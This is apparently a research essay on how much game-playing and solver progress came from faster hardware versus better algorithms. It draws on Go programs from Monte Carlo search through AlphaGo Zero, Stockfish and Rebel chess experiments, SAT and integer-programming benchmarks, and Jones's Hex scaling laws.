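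Extra compute lets this kind of program run more simulations, which helps in two ways. The win rates become more accurate, with random error shrinking roughly as the inverse square root of the number of trials. The tree also grows, mostly along the promising moves, so searched moves replace random ones. With unlimited simulations the program's choice converges on perfect play, but a forecaster can't tell from this guarantee how quickly that happens, and rollouts often evaluate positions wrongly.

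Programs of the older type could make much less use of extra processors. Silver and colleagues ran a tournament in which each rival program had the best hardware it supported. GnuGo, which used the methods that preceded Monte Carlo tree search, ran on a single processor and was rated 431. Fuego and Pachi, two free programs with the newer search, ran on 16 processors each and were rated 1148 and 1298.

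### Gains from each doubling

In 2008 Don Dailey tested how two Go programs improved with more simulations, in a study that Grace summarises. He started MoGo, then among the best programs, at 64 simulations a move and the much weaker FatMan at 1,024, which made them about equally strong, and then repeatedly doubled both numbers. Each doubling added something like 100 Elo points, though the gains shrank as the numbers grew. In the middle of the range, a program won about 65 percent of games against a copy with half the compute. MoGo initially needed a sixteenth of FatMan's simulations to play as well, so its better methods were worth roughly four doublings, although each MoGo simulation may have required more computing.

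Baudiš and Gailly, who wrote Pachi, found a similar curve in 2011. They measured Pachi against a different program, so their result is less open to the self-play objection raised against the chess experiments, but the curve still flattened. Pachi gained even less from extra simulations on clusters of computers that didn't share fast memory.

A gain of 100 points per doubling is about 330 per tenfold increase in compute, slightly above the highest Belle estimate for chess. Grace concluded that hardware could account for around half of all Go progress. If a stone is worth 230 points, compute would have to double slightly more than once a year to account for that share. Price-performance didn't grow that fast, so programmers would also have needed to spend more on hardware. The slopes come only from programs with Monte Carlo tree search, so they don't show what faster machines contributed before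 2006.

### Forecasts before AlphaGo

Hut told The New York Times in 1997 that it might take a hundred years for a computer to beat humans at Go, "maybe even longer." He based this on the weakness of existing programs and gave no figure for computing speed. In a later article, reprinted in the Deccan Herald, the reporter described Hut's view as the prevailing wisdom of the time.

Even a simple brute-force calculation would have given an earlier date. Cutting the time per move from a year and a half to three minutes requires a machine about 260,000 times as fast, or 18 doublings. At one doubling every two years, that machine would arrive in 2033. A 14-ply search would still have been of little use without a way to judge positions, so a forecast of a century makes sense only as a prediction about methods.

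Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, was much more optimistic. In 2007 he argued that the chess approach could master Go within about ten years. His gut feeling, quoted in prostoalex's Slashdot post *Cracking Go*, was that with some optimisation a trillion positions a second would be enough for play at the very highest level. That is 5,000 times Deep Blue's speed. With ideal pruning, such a machine would search about 12 plies of Go in three minutes, the same depth as Deep Blue's basic search in chess.

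ChessBase's *Forget chess* also predicted that brute force would probably solve Go before anyone simulated intuition, because chess had gone that way. Others disagreed with Hsu. Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a response to his article, called Monte Carlo search the most promising direction. By 2014 specialists were openly hopeful about Monte Carlo search, and *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) suggested that programs might use randomness to master the game at last. Coulom was more cautious that year. Asked when a program would win without a handicap, he guessed "maybe ten years" and added that he didn't like to make predictions.

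*AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an analysis by Miles Brundage from the day before the Lee Sedol match, collects some less pessimistic forecasts. In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in computer Go and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. At a conference in early 2015, Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, said superhuman Go would take at most five years. Alex Champandard recalled that, at a meeting about a year earlier, experts on AI in games had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another group could speed up progress. Only this last forecast considers the effect of much higher spending.

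| Forecast | Stated date | Hardware assumption | Error against March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hut, 1997 | 2097 or later | None | 81 years or more too late |
| Hsu, 2007 | By about 2017 | A trillion positions a second | Date correct, method wrong |
| Yamashita, 2011 | 2015 | None stated; past trend continues | About a year too early |
| Coulom, 2014 | About 2024 | None | About 8 years too late |
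| Bowling, 2015 | By early 2020 | None stated | Correct |

Yamashita's forecast came close partly by luck. Brundage notes that progress in KGS ranks slowed after 2011 and then picked up again shortly before AlphaGo, so the same extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date.

### AlphaGo's two networks

DeepMind kept Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo and added two neural networks. The policy network narrows the search by suggesting moves. The value network estimates who is winning, a judgment that earlier programmers had not managed to write as a formula.

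Silver and colleagues first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from KGS games, until it predicted the human player's move 57 percent of the time, compared with a previous best of 44 percent. A second version improved by playing earlier copies of itself. Without any search, it won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The value network learned to predict the winner of games between copies of this second policy network. When the team trained it on many positions from each human game, it memorised the results of those games and did badly on new ones. The team solved this by generating 30 million self-play games and taking one position from each. A single evaluation by the value network was then nearly as accurate as averaging many rollouts by the second policy network, and used 15,000 times less computation.

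In AlphaGo's search the policy network sets the bonus in the selection step. The program picks the move with the highest value of

Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result so far and P is the probability that the policy network gave the move. A move that the network considers likely therefore gets an early trial, and a strange one may never get any. The program scores each new position by averaging the value network's estimate with the result of one fast rollout.

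The team tested AlphaGo's parts separately on one machine. The complete program was rated 2890, which fell to 2416 without the value network and to 2177 without rollouts. The policy network alone, with no search, was rated 1517. In October 2015 a larger version beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in formal games, though he won two of five informal games played with less thinking time.

AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in that match than Deep Blue had against Kasparov. Yet Neil Thompson and colleagues put AlphaGo's computing power at about 7,500 times Deep Blue's. These rough figures imply that AlphaGo spent millions of times as much computing on each position. Hsu made his forecast in positions per second, which was no longer a useful measure because it leaves out the computing spent on each position.

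### Ratings on more processors

Silver and colleagues also measured how AlphaGo's rating changed with hardware. They ran versions with different numbers of ordinary processors (CPUs), graphics processors (GPUs) and search threads (parallel streams of simulations), and gave each version two seconds a move.

| Search threads | CPUs | GPUs | Elo rating | Change from row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
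| 40 | 48 | 1 | 2181 | |
| 40 | 48 | 2 | 2738 | +557 |
| 40 | 48 | 4 | 2850 | +112 |
| 40 | 48 | 8 | 2890 | +40 |
| 12 | 428 | 64 | 2937 | +47 |
| 24 | 764 | 112 | 3079 | +142 |
| 40 | 1,202 | 176 | 3140 | +61 |
| 64 | 1,920 | 280 | 3168 | +28 |

The second GPU added more points than the next 278 combined. With only one GPU, the 40 threads were probably waiting for network evaluations most of the time. The gains further down are uneven for a similar reason, since the number of threads changes along with the number of processors. In a separate series with eight GPUs, going from one thread to two added 190 points, and going from 16 to 32 added 89.

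AlphaGo's largest cluster used 35 times as many GPUs as its best single machine and was rated 278 Elo points higher. That is 180 points per tenfold increase in GPUs, somewhat less than the 200 the Deep Blue team had used in its planning. *Performance Trends in AI* (Constantin, 2017) concludes from the same measurements that exponential growth in hardware produced roughly linear, or even slower, growth in Elo, and that doing better would also require new algorithms. The ratings come from games between versions of AlphaGo, so the self-play objection applies here too.

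The strongest earlier program in the tournament, Crazy Stone, had a rating of 1929 on 32 CPUs. The version of AlphaGo that used 176 GPUs was 1,211 points stronger. How much of this lead came from extra machines depends on which smaller AlphaGo counts as the starting point:

| Starting version | Lead over Crazy Stone | Points from adding hardware up to 176 GPUs | Hardware's share of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
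| 1 GPU | 252 | 959 | 79% |
| 2 GPUs | 809 | 402 | 33% |
| 8 GPUs | 961 | 250 | 21% |

The one-GPU version is a poor baseline because its threads and GPU were badly matched, and the eight-GPU version already had hardware that Crazy Stone couldn't use. We can instead imagine Crazy Stone running on all 1,202 CPUs, a little over five doublings. At 100 points per doubling, its rating would reach about 2450, and probably less, given the diminishing returns measured for similar programs. It would still be almost 700 points behind, so more than half of the lead would be due to the networks, or to the networks together with the GPUs that made them fast enough to use.

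### Brundage's adjustment

Brundage thought people were exaggerating how sudden AlphaGo's success was, because they compared a massive project with small ones. He wanted to adjust for hardware, data and effort before comparing AlphaGo with the earlier trend. AlphaGo's largest version used far more processors than any other Go program on record, and the program trained on a large collection of human games. The DeepMind team had 15 to 20 people, while Go programs usually had one or two authors.

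Brundage pointed out that AlphaGo with one GPU was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone. The gap of 252 points amounts to about one dan. Other programs were catching up by adding neural networks. An experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on KGS in January 2016. Facebook's darkfmcts3, built by one or two researchers and using up to 64 GPUs, had climbed two or three ranks to 5 dan in a few months. Brundage concluded that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of the reported trend, but that nobody could say whether it was ahead of a trend properly adjusted for resources, because hardly anyone modelled such trends.

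He also thought the date depended on hardware. The same methods would probably not have produced a superhuman program ten or twenty years earlier. If they had first been tried that much later, Go programs might have gone straight from amateur to superhuman play, since hardware alone had already taken AlphaGo from amateur to professional strength.

One weak point in his case is the claim that AlphaGo without its tree search outperformed all existing programs that had one. The policy network alone had a rating of 1517, about 400 points below Crazy Stone. Another is that subtracting the contribution of hardware treats it as separate from the method, although earlier programs couldn't have used 176 GPUs. The GPUs were a hardware overhang for Go until someone trained networks to run on them.

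Brundage made his own hardware forecast for the Lee Sedol match. He extended the line relating GPUs to ratings from two seconds a move to about five minutes, a 150-fold increase in compute, and got a rating near 3500, about Lee's level. A rate of 180 points per tenfold increase in compute gives a similar result, since 150 times the compute adds about 390 points to the largest version's 3168, for a total of about 3560. He also expected improvements to the program and gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. The version that beat Lee later got a rating of 3739 with only five seconds a move, so DeepMind's changes since October had contributed more than the extra thinking time in his projection.

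### AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017 DeepMind published *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues), which describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without any human games. It started from random play and used one network both to suggest moves and to evaluate positions, with no rollouts. It ran 1,600 simulations for each move of a practice game. This search usually found better moves than the network's first choice, so the team trained the network to predict the moves the search selected and the winner of the game. The improved network then guided a stronger search in the next round of games.

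They rated the versions in a tournament with five seconds per move. All the programs except the raw network used search. The TPUs in the table are Google's own chips for neural networks.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, raw network without search | Not stated | 3055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat Fan Hui) | 176 GPUs | 3144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol) | 48 TPUs | 3739 |
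| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs | 4858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 5185 |

AlphaGo Zero was 1,446 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee with a twelfth as many chips, though the chips may not have been equally fast. At 180 points per tenfold increase in compute, AlphaGo Lee would have needed roughly a hundred million times its compute to gain as much. This figure shouldn't be taken literally because of self-play bias, but better methods clearly account for the gain. In a separate test on the same training games, changing the type of network added over 600 points, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. In a 2021 discussion with fellow AI forecasters Cotra and Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano put the resulting lead over the earlier trend at about ten years.

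Search still added 2,130 points to the raw network, which chooses a move after a single evaluation. At the speed of the practice games, five seconds allows up to 20,000 simulations, so the average gain was about 500 points per tenfold increase in test-time compute. AlphaGo Fan had gained much less from extra machines, but that comparison started from a program that was already searching. The first few thousand simulations evidently improve play far more than later ones.

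The raw network was nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, which used search and 176 GPUs. DeepMind had in effect moved compute from the match into training. A first version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days and played 4.9 million practice games. At about 150 moves a game and 1,600 simulations a move, that is more than a trillion simulations. The version in the table trained for 40 days and played 29 million games.

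A forecaster who tracked only the hardware used during matches would have seen it shrink as ratings rose sharply. But OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. Better chips explain part of this growth, but most of it came from researchers who found ways to run more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

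## Old and new programs on old and new machines

AlphaGo Zero had better methods, newer chips and far more training compute than earlier Go programs, so its rating alone can't show how much each contributed. Experimenters can sometimes separate the effects of hardware and software by running a new program on an old machine and an old program on a new machine. If hardware and software progress were independent, the gains from each swap would add up to the total, but in practice they often don't.

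### Grace's survey of six areas

In 2013 Grace looked for evidence in existing records. Where she knew only the overall improvement, she subtracted a rough estimate of what hardware had contributed. She concluded that gains from better algorithms had been 50 to 100 percent as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for a third to a half of the total.

| Area | Improvement | Contribution of hardware |
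|---|---|---|
| SAT solving (finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula) | 5–15% a year | Small, since machines changed little |
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year over four decades | About half, with very noisy estimates |
| Go | About a stone a year | Around half |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
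| Mixed-integer programming (planning problems with whole-number quantities) | Speed roughly doubled each year | None in the main test, apparently on fixed machines |
| Machine learning | Shrinking gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

The SAT data are among the most reliable because competition organisers run many programs on the same machines. Grace compared 189 industrial and hand-made problems that appeared in consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011. The best solving time fell by 19 percent a year, though the organisers changed machines in 2011. That rate is above the range in her summary. If hardware doubles in speed every two years, a 19 percent annual cut is about 60 percent as large as the hardware gain on a logarithmic scale. A 10 percent cut, the figure in her conclusion, is 30 percent as large, which is outside her overall range.

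Chess ratings show how easily gains from hardware and software can be confused. The best rating on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list jumped around the end of 2008, but hardly changed in the years before and after. The association had just bought computers with faster processors and four times as many cores, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead at the same time. Two other rating lists showed a large jump without a change in hardware, so the program must have caused much of the increase. The new machines raised the average program's rating on the Swedish list by 120 points.

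Some of Grace's other sources had a reason to emphasise software. The physics figures come from a report that argued for funding large simulations. According to the report, faster computers sped up one class of simulation a thousandfold between 1970 and 1995, and better algorithms sped it up by another factor of ten million. In factoring, people came to use about 10,000 times as much computing time to set records as they had in 1990, and Grace couldn't tell how much of the progress came from the extra computing time.

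The rough equality of hardware and software gains is puzzling, because chip engineers and programmers do different work and there is no obvious reason for their results to improve at the same rate. The economist Robin Hanson raised this puzzle after seeing an early draft of the survey. *"Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains" Released*, from the survey's publisher, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, mentions his discussion. A later review in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) also describes the two as roughly equal in linear programming, SAT solving and games.

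Selection may explain part of it, because people like to write about problems where algorithms have done well. Faster machines may also cause software progress, because they let programmers test more ideas and use methods that were impractical on slower computers. In that case, slower progress in chips would eventually slow progress in software too, and a forecaster couldn't project the two separately.

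Grace suggested that researchers could get better data by running historical programs on modern hardware themselves. Within a few years, people had tried this, and had also tried running modern programs on historical hardware, with both chess programs and SAT solvers.

### Stockfish on a 1994 desktop

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, asked how well a modern chess program would have played on the computers of the 1990s. He used Stockfish 8, one of the strongest programs without a neural network, and simulated the old machines on a modern one:

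1. He limited the number of positions that Stockfish could examine in a game, which imitates a slower processor.
2. He ran 10,000 matches against slower versions of Stockfish and a series of older programs, and used the older programs to fix the rating scale.
3. He used old benchmark results to convert the position limits into processor speeds in MIPS, and then into the years when ordinary computers reached those speeds.

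Stockfish had a rating of about 3400 at 100,000 MIPS, the speed of a computer from 2019. Its rating fell to 2850, Kasparov's level, at 68 MIPS. A desktop computer with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, on sale in 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS, so it could have matched Kasparov three years before Deep Blue did if it had been running Stockfish.

Stockfish gained 550 points as compute rose from 68 to 100,000 MIPS, which is about 3.2 tenfold increases. The average gain was about 174 points per tenfold increase, a little below the 200 that the Deep Blue team had used in its planning. Hippke thought his compute estimates could be off by 20 percent, and certainly by less than 50 percent. An error of 50 percent at one end would change the average by only about ten points.

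Hippke also says that Elo scales approximately with the square of compute, which doesn't match his own graph. The graph plots ratings on a linear axis and compute on a logarithmic one, so a straight line means that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of points. If ratings rose with the square of compute, a tenfold increase would multiply a rating by a hundred. A slope of 174 points per tenfold increase implies that playing strength γ, the quantity behind the Elo formula, grew slightly more slowly than the square root of compute.

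Each doubling of compute adds fewer points as compute grows, which the average doesn't show. In 2021 Hippke reran the test, halving Stockfish's compute many times. Stockfish lost only 14 points from a halving near the top of the range, but far more from each halving at very low compute. In an earlier experiment with another program, Houdini 3, doubling the search from 2,000 to 4,000 positions a move added 303 points, while doubling it from about 2 million to 4 million added 79. The gain per doubling measured on one generation of machines may therefore be badly wrong for the next.

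The comparison with Kasparov is less reliable than the slope. His rating came from games against people, whereas Hippke calibrated Stockfish against other programs. Hippke also kept memory constant, although a 486 would have had much less. He later reported that memory changes Stockfish's rating by only a few points, but others who discussed the test doubted this, because modern programs store a great many positions in memory to avoid searching them twice.

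### What the hardware overhang leaves out

Hippke ran the experiment to measure hardware overhang. Desktop computers in 1994 already had enough compute for champion-level chess, but nobody had a program that could play that well on them. He estimated that the overhang was slightly more than ten years at its largest, or two to three orders of magnitude of compute. The gap is smaller on still older machines because no program can do much with very little compute.

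This estimate includes only the compute needed to play. Stockfish's developers test their changes in huge numbers of fast games before releasing the program for laptops and phones. John Kominek points out in *The future of computer chess*, a TalkChess forum discussion, that the test computers amount to a supercomputer cluster. A 486 could have run Stockfish 8, but programmers in 1994 had no comparable way to develop it. The practical overhang was therefore less than ten years, perhaps much less.

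The overhang also depends on how well a new method suits old chips. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, performed worse on slow processors. It reached a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, while Stockfish 8 reached the same rating with about half the compute. Older machines may not have enough memory to run the larger networks.

### An old program on a modern server

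Hippke tried the opposite swap in 2021, after Paul Christiano asked for it. He used Rebel 6, a strong 1990s program rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium. He first played 1,000 games between Rebel and Stockfish 14 on equal modern hardware, and Stockfish won them all. That result couldn't be used to estimate how much stronger Stockfish was, so he played 1,911 more games, this time against Stockfish 13. Rebel drew 18 and lost the rest.

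From those draws he estimated a gap of 941 points, give or take 63. Stockfish's rating under these conditions was 3630, which puts Rebel at 2689. Rebel had gained 274 points from about 200 times as much compute, or some 120 points per tenfold increase. The gap between Rebel on its old machine and Stockfish on a modern one was 1,215 points, so the faster hardware closed 23 percent of it. The starting ratings of the two programs appear to come from different lists, and any mismatch between the lists would shift the 274-point estimate by the same amount.

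Hippke also compared a 2013 version of Stockfish with a 2021 version. A good desktop processor became about eight times as fast over those years. Eight times as much compute gave the older version 189 points, but it needed 32 times as much to match the newer one.

| Comparison | Rating gap | Closed by faster hardware | Hardware's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 3 and 13, ratings from many opponents | 379 | 189 | 50% |
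| Stockfish 3 and 13, ratings from self-play | 631 | 189 | 30% |
| Rebel 6 and Stockfish 13 | 1,215 | 274 | 23% |

The first two rows directly measure self-play bias, which was hard to determine in the older chess experiments. The gap between Stockfish versions looked two-thirds larger when the Stockfish team tested them against each other than when they played a wide range of programs.

Hardware's share is also smaller over the longer period. Hippke's explanation is that each further doubling of compute adds fewer points, so an old program can never close a large gap with faster hardware alone.

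### Christiano's two matches

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) divided chess progress into three parts: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. Ordinary estimates of software progress mix the first and third. He proposed two matches to separate them and offered up to $10,000 for a convincing result.

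In one match, the old program runs on the hardware of its own time, and the experimenter finds how little compute the new program needs to beat it. This measures how much programmers have improved at the task the old program's authors were working on. In the other match, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the experimenter finds how much compute the old program needs to keep up. This result also includes whatever the new program gains from being designed for a large machine.

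Christiano wanted the memory to match the old machine's, and he wanted to exclude stored openings and endgames if producing them had required more compute than the old programmers had available. His preferred old program was Fritz, which won the 1995 computer world championship on an ordinary processor. Comparing a special-purpose machine such as Deep Blue with a cheap modern computer would have been misleading.

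Nobody ran exactly this experiment, but Christiano estimated its result for 1995 from Hippke's graphs. He estimated that someone could have won that championship with about a fiftieth of the winner's compute by using modern algorithms, or for far less than a thousandth of the winner's spending on compute by running the old algorithms on modern hardware. By this measure hardware had improved much more than software. He used Stockfish 8 because later versions contain a neural network, and the compute used to train it would have complicated the comparison.

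For the level of play that programs had reached by 2015, his answer was the opposite. Software looks far more important, because old algorithms basically can't play that well on any affordable computer. Both answers are correct for the same programs and machines and differ only in the level of play required.

Someone who replied to Christiano sketched a formula in which this happens even if software improves steadily. It treats a rating as the sum of a slowly growing function of compute C and a steady gain from software over time t:

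rating = log(log C) + t

If compute grows exponentially, log C is proportional to time, and with suitable units it equals t. The rating is then log t + t, and it grows at a rate of

1/t + 1

Here 1/t is the contribution of hardware and 1 is the contribution of software. At t = 0.5, hardware contributes twice as much as software, and at t = 4 only a quarter as much. The formula was only a guess about the shape of chess progress, and its author expected other problems to scale differently. Still, if returns to compute diminish like this, we can't assume that hardware's share of progress in one period will hold in another.

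### Adapting software to larger machines

A hypothetical example shows how much adapting a program to faster hardware could add. Suppose that an old program has a rating of 2400 and a new one 2500 when each searches 100,000 positions a move. The new program gains 200 points for each tenfold increase in compute. The old program gained as much on smaller machines, but beyond 100,000 positions it gains only 50, because its programmers never had computers that fast and had no reason to fix the problems that appear at that scale.

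On the old machine, the new program can match the old one with about a third of the compute. On a machine that examines 100 million positions a move, the new program is rated 3100 and the old one 2550, and the old program would need 100 billion times as much compute to catch up. Most of this larger software advantage comes from adaptation, which programmers could not have used in the old program's day.

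There is some evidence that newer chess programs gain more from extra search than older ones. Houdini 3, from around 2013, gained 557 rating points when its search rose from 128,000 to 4 million positions a move. Rebel, an older program, started from a similar number of positions and gained half as much from a much larger increase. Houdini's figure comes from self-play and may be inflated, but if it were scaled down by the same proportion as Stockfish's self-play ratings, it would still be about 335 points.

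In *The future of computer chess*, Srdja Matovic relays an estimate by two chess programmers that modern techniques would add about 200 points to 1980s programs on the 6502, an 8-bit chip used in early chess computers. This estimated gain is small compared with the advantage that new programs have on new machines.

Other participants thought the evidence pointed the other way. They discussed a test in which Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, played a 2020 version of Stockfish without a neural network. Each ran on one core of a 2020 machine, and Fruit had 1,000 times as long to think. Stockfish won easily. In *The future of computer chess*, forum member Christopher Whittington objected that much of this software progress had been physically impossible before computers had enough memory and speed. The chess programmer Ronald de Man replied that a 2005 computer could have run that version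 of Stockfish perfectly well, and that the speed of a single processor core had probably increased less than tenfold since then.

In November 2025, Kominek published a more systematic test. He set how many positions five versions of Stockfish examined per move, doubled the number repeatedly, and recorded how many points each doubling added.

| Stockfish version | Largest gain from one doubling (Elo points) |
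|---|---|
| 1.31 | 100 |
| 2.11 | 119 |
| 5 | 150 |
| 11 | 229 |
| 16 | 319 |

Newer versions make better use of extra compute, as the adaptation hypothesis predicts. But version 16 made its largest gain when examining very few positions, where a program designed mainly for large machines should have little advantage. Kominek concluded that software had contributed much more than speed. Differences between the versions complicate his comparison. The work per position changed by a factor of about two, and version 16 relies on a pretrained neural network. But version 11, which had no such network, still gained more than twice as much from its best doubling as version 1.31 did.

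Kominek also estimates that ratings in his test can't rise much above 4000, because games between nearly perfect players almost always end in draws. Near that limit, neither better software nor faster hardware can add many points. Stockfish's developers reported that version 17.1 gained up to 20 points over its predecessor in their own tests.

### SAT solvers twenty years apart

Chess is an unusual problem to generalise from, partly because people have improved chess programs steadily for so long. In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) ran both old and new SAT solvers on both old and new machines. A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables and looks for values that make the whole formula true, or shows that none exist. Some of the formulas used in SAT competitions come from industrial applications.

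The experiment used three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019. The old machine, from 1999, had a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and the new one had a 2019 server processor. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 problems. The table gives the average number of problems solved.

| | 1999 machine | 2019 machine |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers | 53 | 80 |
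| New solvers | 94 | 191 |

New solvers on the old machine did slightly better than old solvers on the new machine. The two combinations tie at 124 if one counts every problem that at least one solver in a group solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had been at least as important as hardware.

The averages also show why dividing the progress between hardware and solvers by percentage can mislead. The new machine alone added 27 solved problems and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, so about half of the improvement appeared only when both changed. Hardware accounts for 20 percent of the progress if the machine is upgraded first, but 70 percent if the solvers are. Some of this combined effect comes from counting solved problems, since a moderate speed-up can bring many problems under the 900-second limit at once.

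The results for individual solvers are better evidence of adaptation. MapleSat19, which won the 2019 competition, solved the most problems on the new machine, 195, but only 77 on the old one. Glucose, from 2016, solved 188 on the new machine and 106 on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected that MapleSat19's developers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Twenty years of faster chips hardly helped the 1996 solver Grasp, which solved 73 problems on the old machine and 76 on the new one.

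The choice of problems may favour either side. Developers had often used this set to tune their solvers, which helps the newer ones. But the three researchers had to leave out many large modern problems that wouldn't fit on the old machine, and the new solvers might have shown a bigger advantage on those.

### Integer programming

A linear program is a planning problem, such as choosing how much of each product a factory should make to earn the most from limited materials. In mixed-integer programming, some quantities must be whole numbers, which makes the problem much harder. Companies pay for fast solvers, so old commercial versions still exist for comparison.

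Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, compared the best result from several solvers of about 2001 with the best from several recent ones. To measure the effect of hardware separately, they ran the same old solver on a Pentium III and on a modern desktop processor. Its average time on 16 problems fell from 1,146 seconds to 56, about a twentyfold speed-up. A newer version of the solver took 121 seconds when all the modern processor's cores were busy, so the speed-up from hardware also depends on how busy the processor is.

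| | Hardware speed-up | Software speed-up | Combined | Software's share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming | 20 | 9 | 180 | 42% |
| Mixed-integer programming | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 57% |

The averages conceal enormous variation. In a sample of nine mixed-integer problems, the combined speed-up ranged from 33 to 43,725.

Other estimates of software progress are thousands of times larger than Koch and colleagues' factor of 50. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) cites a 780,000-fold software speed-up for mixed-integer programming between 1991 and 2015, and a hardware speed-up of about 570,000-fold. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) describes a test on 1,892 problems in which solvers on fixed hardware doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years, a total speed-up of roughly 680,000-fold. A factor of 780,000 in 24 years is 76 percent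 a year, compared with 22 percent for Koch and colleagues' estimate.

The larger estimates include the 1990s, when solvers may have improved faster, and they use different problems. Time limits can also shrink the measured speed-up. If an old solver would need a month but the experimenter stops it after a day, and a new solver takes one second, the recorded speed-up is 86,400 instead of about 2.6 million. Koch and colleagues say their averages considerably understate algorithmic progress for this kind of reason. The old solvers could not solve 156 of the 240 benchmark problems at all, but the new ones could.

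However, Koch and colleagues' software factor includes some help from hardware. They let the new solvers use eight processor cores, while the old ones could use only one on mixed-integer problems. A program written for one core doesn't get faster when a chip has eight, so they count the gain from the other seven cores as software, although that gain required both new chips and programmers who redesigned the solvers to use them.

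## Scaling laws for programs that learn by playing themselves

Programmers had changed the chess engines and solvers in these comparisons in many ways at once, so it was hard to tell how much compute alone had contributed. With programs that learn from their own games, a researcher can better isolate the effect of compute by keeping the training method fixed, training hundreds of programs with different amounts of compute, and having them play each other. If a simple formula fits their ratings, that formula is a scaling law, and the researcher can use it to predict how strong a larger program would be before training it.

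### How AlphaZero-style training works

AlphaZero extends the method of AlphaGo Zero from Go to chess and shogi (Japanese chess). The network learns from the searches and results of its own practice games. It learns what share of the search went to each legal move, not just which move the program played.

In an example from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026), the network may at first favour a move that wins a pawn. The search finds a dangerous reply and examines a safer move more. The network then learns to favour the safer move before any search, so the next search starts from a better guess.

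Most of the training compute goes into the searches during practice games. Neumann and Gros did not count the compute used to adjust the network, because in their experiments the network evaluated about 2,000 positions for each one it was trained on. Only the searches in a real match count as test-time compute.

### Hex on seven board sizes

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) studies Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board and each tries to connect two opposite sides. The rules are the same at every board size, so Jones could make the game harder just by enlarging the board, from 3×3 up to 9×9. An existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on all of these boards. Jones set its rating to zero, so weaker players have negative ratings.

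He trained about 200 networks, from a single neuron up to eight layers of 1,024 neurons, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. Every program searched a tree of 64 positions per move, both in training and in the rating games. The snapshots played about 700 million games, 1,024 for each pair. The training took about 500 hours on one graphics processor.

For each board, Jones took the highest rating that any snapshot had reached with a given amount of training compute. These best ratings stay flat at the level of random play, then rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, and flatten again at perfect play. For a board n cells wide and training compute of C operations, the rising part is:

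rating = 510 × log10(C) − 430 × n − 4400

The rating can't go above zero or below the level of random play, which is 570 − 270 × n according to the fit. The table shows the formula's results for four of the boards.

| Board | Rating of random play | Training compute for perfect play (operations) |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 | −240 | 1.4 × 10^11 |
| 5×5 | −780 | 7 × 10^12 |
| 7×7 | −1320 | 3.4 × 10^14 |
| 9×9 | −1860 | 1.6 × 10^16 |

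Each extra row and column multiplies the compute needed for perfect play by seven. Jones also writes that the gap between random and perfect play grows by 500 points with each increase in board size. His fitted numbers give 270, which better matches the gap of about 2,000 points he reports for the 9×9 board.

Jones found no amount of compute at which ratings suddenly jumped, as they might if a program learned a key idea all at once. He thought this might be specific to games with such simple rules.

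The slope of about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute means that a program with twice its opponent's training compute wins about 70 percent of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and compares it to a game of chance in which each player draws as many random numbers as they have compute, and the highest number wins. A player who draws 200 numbers against an opponent's 100 wins two-thirds of the time. Strength in this game is exactly proportional to compute, which corresponds to 400 points per tenfold increase. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same 400 points as a reference line for how well AI agents use extra test-time compute. Hex programs did somewhat better than this line. Their playing strength γ grows as compute to the power of about 1.3 instead of 1, so the comparison with random draws is only approximate.

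The slope also depends on how one calculates the ratings. When Jones rated the programs only by their games against one top program, the slope rose to 600 points per tenfold increase in compute. The top program had learned the same way as the others, so this check doesn't rule out self-play bias.

### Predicting large boards from small ones

Jones then fitted his formula to only the smallest boards and used it to predict the curves for larger ones. The predictions were accurate, and their error shrank exponentially as he added more board sizes to the fit. This matters for forecasting because experiments on small boards take much less compute. By the formula, perfect play on the 7×7 board takes about a fiftieth of what the 9×9 board needs.

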